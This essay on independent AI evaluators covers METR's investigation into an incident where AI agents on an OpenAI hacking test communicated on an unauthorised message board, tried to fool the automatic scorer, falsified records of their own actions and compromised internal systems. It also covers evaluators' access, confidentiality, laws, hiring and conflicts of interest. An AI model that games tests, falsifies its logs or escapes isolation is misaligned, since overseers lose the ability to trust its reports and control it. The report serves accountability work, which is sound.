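OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and some had been given impossible tasks by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

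The agents mainly tried to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also studied ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already described agents that broke rules to finish hard tasks, but the scale of the cooperation was new.

Before the work began, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. They covered which models took part, their instructions, their main actions, their reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators were not to assess:

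- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes worked

OpenAI also limited the period covered to 26 June through 13 July, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed a fuller investigation a day before the agreement. It would trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's fixes would work, and it could take weeks or months.

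The investigators had limited access to data at first, but OpenAI gave them more when they asked. The original plan was two days with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then found they had mistaken the name of a leading agent for a stage of the agents' project. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages to check that the new set was nearly complete.

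Three people could not read all this, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need almost 100 working years to read the roughly 1,300 that the team reviewed. The team therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and METR expects that other mistakes remain.

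The team also could not run the internal model that was behind most of the activity and about 90 per cent of the final transcripts. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether an agent would still join the attack if its instructions were changed.

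OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, so METR paraphrased others. METR said that OpenAI had cut nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted a cut. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

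OpenAI deserves credit for giving outsiders access while its own inquiry was still under way, but it decided what they could ask. In US aircraft accident investigations, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate, can demand records and publishes its own analysis. Manufacturers supply expertise but do not set the questions.

### What access costs the assessor

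An assessor that sees company secrets has to organise its work around protecting them. METR, for example, sorts information into six confidentiality levels. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even with colleagues who know which model it is.

The rules also limit what staff say in public. They may comment on a company using only public information, and should avoid sweeping claims, such as saying that no company has a model close to a certain ability. They should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because someone could combine several such answers to work out which model it does have. METR also warns them about forecasting on public prediction markets where they might have inside knowledge. These precautions are reasonable, but they leave some of the best-informed people outside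 the companies less free to speak than researchers who have never signed an agreement.

METR also checks the backgrounds of new staff, restricts which software its computers can run and tests its security at least once a year. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The nonprofit has a few dozen staff and has to spend money on security that it could otherwise spend on research.

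Assessors often have very little time. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, Financial Times, 2025) reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside testers days for assessments that had once taken months. A short test can produce no result. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo saw many signs that the model recognised that it was being tested, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

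Companies have also delayed access or kept control of publication. Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) found that most leading companies had not yet given the British government's institute the early access they had agreed to five months before. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before it was published. METR disclosed this condition and said it applied to none of its other reports. Anthropic also reviewed METR's first sabotage review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, but made no changes.

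A complete withdrawal of access would be hard to detect. A company can let an agreement expire without giving a reason, and METR's confidentiality rules discourage staff from confirming that they have no access. The public might notice only that METR had stopped publishing reviews of that company.

### From informal pilots to embedded staff

METR wrote that nobody should regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit, and that it had not meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight. It had signed nondisclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that its results would affect a release, and it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

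METR now publishes its conclusions and can disclose that a company has used its right to redact. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

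Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and promised evaluators the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. He hoped this pilot would lead to the promised access.

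METR still lacks some of a financial auditor's powers. The law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, and an auditor can refuse to approve them. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but it cannot stop a release or make the company correct a problem. Full access alone would not make its tests reliable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes.

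### Access by law

*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* points out that American federal law does not require frontier companies to undergo an independent assessment of the risks inside them. In March 2025 METR suggested that the government prepare to require external oversight of safety plans for projects above a certain scale.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

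Signatories must normally have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, as well as testing it themselves. They may skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. After release, they must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies still choose most of their own assessors, so they still have an incentive to choose lenient ones.

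The AI Act itself comes much closer to compulsory access. The European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may use this power only in certain cases, such as when a company's documents are not enough to establish whether it has complied.

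California and New York mostly require disclosure. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, state how far outside evaluators were involved, though a company could comply by saying that none were. The law also protects some employees who report serious dangers, but it may not cover a METR researcher working in Anthropic's offices, who is not an Anthropic employee. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required yearly outside audits.

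Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Law or proposal | What a company would have to do | Who could examine its models |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Evaluators, mostly of the company's choice |
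| EU AI Act | Give access when the Commission evaluates a model | The Commission and its experts |
| California's law | Publish a framework, disclose outside evaluation, report serious incidents | No outsider has a right to |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No outsider has a right to |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Undergo federal evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | A federal regulator |
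| MONITOR Act (bill) | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | A federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Accept government evaluators inside the company | Government evaluators |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Apollo wants, except that the embedded evaluators would work for the government. The MONITOR Act would require approval at release, which would be too late for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and only one Republican supports the draft so far.

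Congress can also investigate a single incident. According to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack to prepare for a subcommittee inquiry. Unlike METR, a congressional committee can compel testimony and documents. But the committee has no staff of AI researchers to read thousands of transcripts, so it would need help from a group like METR to interpret them.

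One advantage of voluntary access is that a company may share more than a law would require. Within three weeks, OpenAI twice expanded the data it gave METR because both wanted a better answer, whereas a company facing a legal demand might hand over only what the law listed. A legal minimum would still let companies offer more, and it would matter most for companies that never volunteer, since METR's reports cover only those that agreed to take part.

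### Protecting researchers whom nobody invited

Researchers who test public products without a company's invitation can break the terms of use by trying to get past a model's safeguards. The company can then close their accounts or threaten legal action, for example under American laws against unauthorised computer access.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the usual rules for reporting security flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. If a company promised only not to sue, it could still quickly end a project by suspending the researchers' accounts.

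Companies fear that anyone they catch misusing a model would claim to be a researcher. The paper suggests letting a trusted third party, such as a university, decide who qualifies, and giving people with suspended accounts a way to appeal. A university could also vouch for a doctoral student the companies don't know.

The US Copyright Office considered a narrower protection in 2024. Researchers had asked for an exemption from the ban on bypassing digital locks so that they could study bias and other flaws in AI systems. The office recommended against it, partly because it thought the obstacles came mainly from other sources, such as companies' terms of use. The exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account.

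The European code of practice already contains a version of the safe harbour. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators to whom they give access after a model's release, provided the evaluators do not misuse users' data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. A company can normally delay publication of a finding for no more than 30 business days after learning of it. The protection does not cover everyone who buys a subscription, and it does not give anyone access to unreleased models.

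## Whether outside organisations can hire and keep researchers

An assessor needs researchers to make use of a company's offer of access. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in summer 2026 that METR could raise the money to grow several times over but could not find the people. METR then had 35 staff, and governments, companies and even religious groups were asking it for help, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview.

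If METR divided its 25 technical staff equally among the five companies it has worked with and did no other research, each company would get five people.

### Who does the work

Research scientists choose what to study and interpret the results, and engineers build the software that runs the experiments. Operations staff handle hiring, money and computers. Lawyers negotiate access and confidentiality agreements, and policy staff explain the findings to governments.

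In a very small organisation, a few people do several operations jobs. Apart Research names a chief executive, two research scientists, three engineers and two people who run its training events, but nobody with a title in law, finance or recruitment. METR has seven operations staff, about one for every four technical staff. METR's *Director of Operations*, a job advert from when the operations team had about five people, lists the team's responsibilities as legal matters, finance, IT, personnel and recruiting.

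LawZero is not much larger than METR but already has separate executives for most of these functions. LawZero's *Team* lists vice-presidents for talent, legal affairs, development and operations, and marketing and communications. Of the six senior managers below the two co-presidents, only two direct research. This structure would be top-heavy if LawZero meant to stay at 40 people, but it plans to become much bigger.

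| Date | LawZero's staff |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | About 15 |
| February 2026 | About 30 |
| July 2026 | About 40 |
| Mid-2027 (plan) | 100 |
| Later years (hope) | Well over 300 |

LawZero added about two people a month in its first year. To reach 100 staff on time, it must add five a month, on top of replacing anyone who leaves. Its early budget allowed for growth. Bengio expected the first $30 million to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). That is $20 million a year, or $1.3 million for each of the original staff, far more than their salaries could have cost.

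### How many people work on AI safety

About 1,000 people worked full time on AI safety outside the frontier companies in 2025, according to the most detailed public count, published that September. Its compiler searched for AI safety organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had working on safety. The estimates total about 620 people in technical research and 490 in governance, policy and advocacy, or roughly 530 and 470 excluding those counted at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

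Some of these people work for governments. Without the British, American and European public bodies on the list, the total is about 860. That still includes people at university groups and start-ups, so charities like METR employ only some of them.

The count is rough. It lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and gives LawZero 10 people when it had at least 15. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. A member of a Cambridge centre thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed for it worked on the risks of very advanced AI. The list also includes few Chinese groups and omits academics who study safety outside safety organisations.

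Those academics may be the largest omission. A separate tracker, which uses a language model to classify papers by title and abstract, found 954 papers on frontier AI safety in 2026. Only 150 of them involved a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. A METR or LawZero recruiter who looks only at people in dedicated safety organisations would therefore miss most of those who publish on the subject.

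### Salaries and shares

METR has raised its pay sharply. In 2024 it advertised $158,000 to $365,000 for a research scientist. In early 2026 it offered $250,000 to $450,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, and more for exceptional people. By August it was offering up to $503,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*.

Smaller organisations pay much less. In *Research Scientist and Research Engineer roles*, an advert for jobs starting by March 2026, Timaeus offered contractors $50 to $100 an hour, about 30 per cent more than its ordinary salaries.

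The table converts hourly, weekly and monthly pay to a full year. The university figure is a rough typical range.

| Post | Pay for a full year |
|---|---|
| METR, evaluations, 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 |
| METR, head of operations, 2024 | $209,000–$276,000 |
| Timaeus, research contractor, 2026 | $104,000–$208,000 |
| Anthropic fellow, 2026 | About $200,000 |
| MATS fellow, early 2027 | $76,800, plus housing and meals |
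| Postdoctoral researcher at an American university | $60,000–$80,000 |

An Anthropic fellow, who may be new to the field, earns about as much as Timaeus' best-paid contractors. Universities and many charities can't come close to METR's salaries. At the middle of METR's latest salary range, 25 technical staff would cost almost $10 million a year in base pay, more than METR's total spending in 2024.

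METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", but frontier companies also pay their staff in shares, which a charity cannot do. METR's benefits include 21 weeks of parental leave, free lunches and dinners, and pension contributions that match the employee's own up to 8 per cent of salary. These are generous, but worth far less than a large grant of shares in a company whose value is rising.

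Companies usually grant a fixed number of shares, which the employee receives in instalments over several years, so the value of the grant depends on the share price. Suppose, for illustration, that a company and METR both pay a researcher $400,000 a year, and the company adds shares worth $1.6 million at the time of the offer, paid in equal instalments over four years. The shares would add $400,000 a year at that price, or $800,000 a year if the price doubled before the first instalment.

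| Share price after the offer | Company pay per year | METR pay per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 80% | $480,000 | $400,000 | 1.2 |
| Stays the same | $800,000 | $400,000 | 2 |
| Triples | $1,600,000 | $400,000 | 4 |

A crash in the frontier companies' value would narrow the gap, but it might not help charities recruit. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely an 80 per cent fall is within two years. One commenter on the draft relayed an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have much of their wealth invested in AI, so the charities' income might fall along with the companies' shares.

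Anthropic has now listed on the stock market, which should make it easier for its staff to sell their shares. Some may then feel wealthy enough to accept a charity's salary, while others will stay to collect shares they have not yet received.

### Many applicants, few supervisors

METR struggles to fill its posts, but MATS, the training programme that began at Stanford, turns away about 19 in 20 applicants. MATS says around 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. It used a language model to screen out those who clearly fell short, then used language models to score the others' research, technical and personal skills. About 600 then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers.

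Many people want to do this research, but there are too few experienced researchers who can choose a good question and supervise others. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations with money often still could not grow, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors. They hired people who needed little supervision and relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they trusted. MATS benefits from any finding that fellowships matter, but this finding is slightly unfavourable to MATS because a fellowship mostly produces juniors.

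Several of Teichman's interviewees said that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. MATS offers a funded extension of six to twelve months, and its *Summer 2026* reports that about 80 per cent of recent fellows who applied received one. An extension gives an employer much better evidence than the first twelve weeks, but it occupies a mentor for longer.

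MATS has trained more than 500 researchers since late 2021. It says about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and about 10 per cent have helped found an organisation or research team, including Apollo and Timaeus. The 80 per cent includes people who do safety research at frontier companies, so it does not show how many work outside them.

MATS moved to three programmes a year in 2026. If each took 120 people, MATS would train 360 a year, more than a third of the number who worked on AI safety outside AI companies in 2025. Independent organisations could not hire that many without far more supervisors.

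New organisations can make the shortage worse. Resolution acknowledges that too few experienced researchers are available to found teams, and that it may be competing for them. It does not plan to hire anyone who still needs substantial mentoring, and admits that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers. Established groups also recruit from each other, which may be good in each case but doesn't add researchers to the field. METR's staff list now includes Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation for Redwood Research, and Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on AI at Open Philanthropy.

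Universities have traditionally supplied experienced researchers. A doctorate gives a student years of supervised practice instead of three months, but years are a long time in AI, and companies recruit many of the best students and their supervisors. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. If professors leave, universities will also train fewer of the people METR and LawZero want to hire in five years.

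A joint appointment avoids some of this damage because the professor keeps a university post and students while spending part of the week at an independent organisation. LawZero lists academics from the Université de Montréal, Polytechnique Montréal and the University of Toronto among the people associated with it. This arrangement gives LawZero senior advice without taking professors away from their departments entirely, but a professor with two jobs has less time to supervise in either. The university must also agree, and Oxford refused when Allan Dafoe wanted to combine his post there with one at DeepMind.

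### Moves in both directions

People move between the companies and outside bodies often enough that many researchers have worked in both.

| Person | From | To | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | GovAI | DeepMind | Offer of a senior job |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic | To help design Claude's character |
| Geoffrey Irving | DeepMind | UK AI Security Institute | To advise on policy |
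| Geoffrey Irving | UK AI Security Institute | Resolution | Family move to California |
| Adam Tauman Kalai | OpenAI | RESI | To start the institute |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | METR | To hold AI companies accountable |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | METR | Concern about increasingly capable systems |

Benton and Engels left within weeks of each other, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Benton thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

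Most of the moves in the table are away from the companies, but this doesn't show that most moves overall are in that direction. A researcher who resigns from Anthropic with a warning is more likely to make the news than one who leaves a charity for a better salary.

The main independent organisations do not appear to publish how many staff leave each year or where they go, though this data would be easy to collect. The available figures mostly cover former trainees instead. A manual review of about 650 people from nine fellowships, including those of MATS and GovAI, estimated that about 30, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. The reviewer produced this figure quickly, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of safety work. More than a tenth of the group had gone on to another fellowship, which is consistent with Teichman's account of junior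 researchers waiting to be hired.

MATS's survey of its alumni is less useful. Only 123 people answered, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. For the most recent group, the reported figures are 94 per cent working at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent at a frontier company. Both figures could be right only if almost everyone worked on safety inside a company, which contradicts what MATS reports elsewhere.

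METR had an estimated 31 staff in the 2025 count and 35 the following August. A net gain of about four, in a year when METR raised its pay and had plenty of money, could mean that hiring was slow, that people left, or that METR was very selective. METR could settle the question by publishing how many technical staff leave each year and how many of them join a company it has assessed.

### Knowledge and reluctance

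A researcher who leaves a company knows how its staff train models, where its records are and which of its reassurances to question. Outsiders need that knowledge because they can't ask for a document they don't know exists. Confidentiality agreements stop former employees from revealing specific secrets, but those employees still know how such a company operates.

Moving can also change what a researcher thinks is worth doing. When Irving left DeepMind in December 2023, he thought he was giving up technical safety research, because he believed most of it belonged inside a company. Irving (2026), in *Reflections on AISI*, calls this "a bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". He still thinks some research is easiest inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale training or full access to the newest model's internals. But people who do that research can easily come to believe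 that nothing else matters. If his experience is typical, staff who have worked only at frontier companies may undervalue independent research, and people who have never worked at one may underestimate what access makes possible.

The worry is that an assessor might go easy on a company because it could be their next employer. This could matter even to someone with no wish to leave METR today, since a job at a successful company could pay several times as much, as the table of invented salaries illustrates.

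Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. The article quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley that hosts some company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

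The comparison with accountants sets a fair standard, but METR would find it harder to meet. An accounting firm has thousands of people to choose from and can usually find someone who doesn't know the client. METR has 25 technical staff in a field where most people know one another, so removing everyone with a friend at Anthropic might leave too few to do the work.

METR's record also counts against the claim that outside assessors are mainly protecting their job prospects. In 2026 it published pointed criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, which assessors with that motive would probably have softened. A good researcher may also have little to fear from offending one company, because other companies and charities want to hire them. Social ties are harder to escape, since a researcher who changes jobs in Berkeley keeps the same friends.

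Hiring people from the companies probably helps assessors more than it harms them, provided the new hires don't start by assessing their old colleagues or keep shares in their old employer. Moves into the companies are more troubling when an assessor negotiates for a job while still writing a report. The public would seldom know about this, because job negotiations are private.

In a more visible British conflict of interest, Matt Clifford resigned in September 2026 as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, because he also had a job at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, he agreed to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, while the government looked for a successor. A critic who welcomed the resignation still wanted to see the conflict-of-interest assessments and learn how the situation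 had arisen. Anyone can identify this conflict because both posts were public, but it is rarely public knowledge that an assessor hopes to get a job next year.

### Shared directors and advisers

The organisations also share senior people. LawZero's *Beth Barnes* profiles METR's chief executive, who appears on LawZero's site in what seems to be an advisory role. Geoffrey Irving and the chief executive of Transluce, a research group that builds tools for understanding AI systems, also appear there in what seem to be advisory roles. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* still describes Irving as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute.

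Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, sits on Apart's board. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, is on the boards of the London Initiative for Safe AI and Catalyze Impact, advises five other organisations, and recommends grants through the funding platform Manifund. He therefore has some say in who gets trained, which new groups get help and which projects receive money.

A director has more power than an adviser, because directors vote on the budget and can dismiss the chief executive. Barnes, METR's chief executive, advises LawZero, which gives METR no control over it but could complicate an assessment. If LawZero finishes its Scientist AI and wants an independent organisation to test it, METR would be an obvious choice. Barnes could stay out of that assessment, but her staff would still be judging a project she had helped.

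The overlap exists because few people understand both AI safety and how to run a small charity, so a new group asks those who have already done it. They can warn a founder about a bad contract or a poor hire. But groups that mostly consult the same dozen people may make the same mistakes, and a young researcher who disagrees with those people may have trouble getting a job, a grant or a reference.

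The field's shared background has also become a political problem. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. An evaluator needs people outside its own circle to believe its reports, and hiring mainly on friends' recommendations makes that harder, even though a link to the movement doesn't make a test result wrong. Apart has hired people from the UK AI Security Institute and Cambridge, and LawZero's executive director came from a company that made AI for buildings. Recruiting more widely in this way would help with both the political problem and the staff shortage.

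### AI agents as research staff

AI agents can already write code, run experiments and do original mathematics, so a small organisation might need fewer people. RESI, for example, wants agents to suggest ideas, look for flaws in definitions and check proofs.

Agents seem most likely to replace the junior staff whom organisations already struggle to supervise. The people Teichman interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They also found that senior engineers, who are the hardest to hire, got much more out of AI tools because they could recognise and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted the AI's code, which someone later had to rewrite.

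An organisation that gives its routine experiments to AI agents has less reason to hire beginners. People learn to judge research by doing it under supervision, so this could leave the field with even fewer experienced researchers later. Resolution suggests creating posts like postdoctoral fellowships, in which younger researchers could pursue their own ideas, but it expects other organisations to provide most of the training.

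Agents also cost money. MATS will give technical fellows in early 2027 up to $16,000 a month for computing, two and a half times their $6,400 stipend. Resolution's first fundraising target is $1.25 million to $3.75 million for each employee it plans to have within two years, partly because automated research uses many tokens. Resolution doesn't say how long the money should last. A group that can't raise such sums may fall behind even if its researchers are just as good.

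Resolution is also recruiting security staff, because companies may not otherwise trust it with their best agents. Automation therefore creates some jobs as well as removing others. A small charity that can't afford security staff may have to do its research with weaker agents.

Assessors also face the problem that their most capable AI assistant may be the model they are assessing, or a closely related one. METR faced this problem in the Hugging Face investigation. Resolution plans to have models from different families check each other's work, and an assessor could do the same with a model from a competitor of the company being assessed. But it would need the company's permission to show that model confidential records, and the company might well refuse. An open-weight model running on the assessor's own computers would avoid the need for permission, but it would be less capable.
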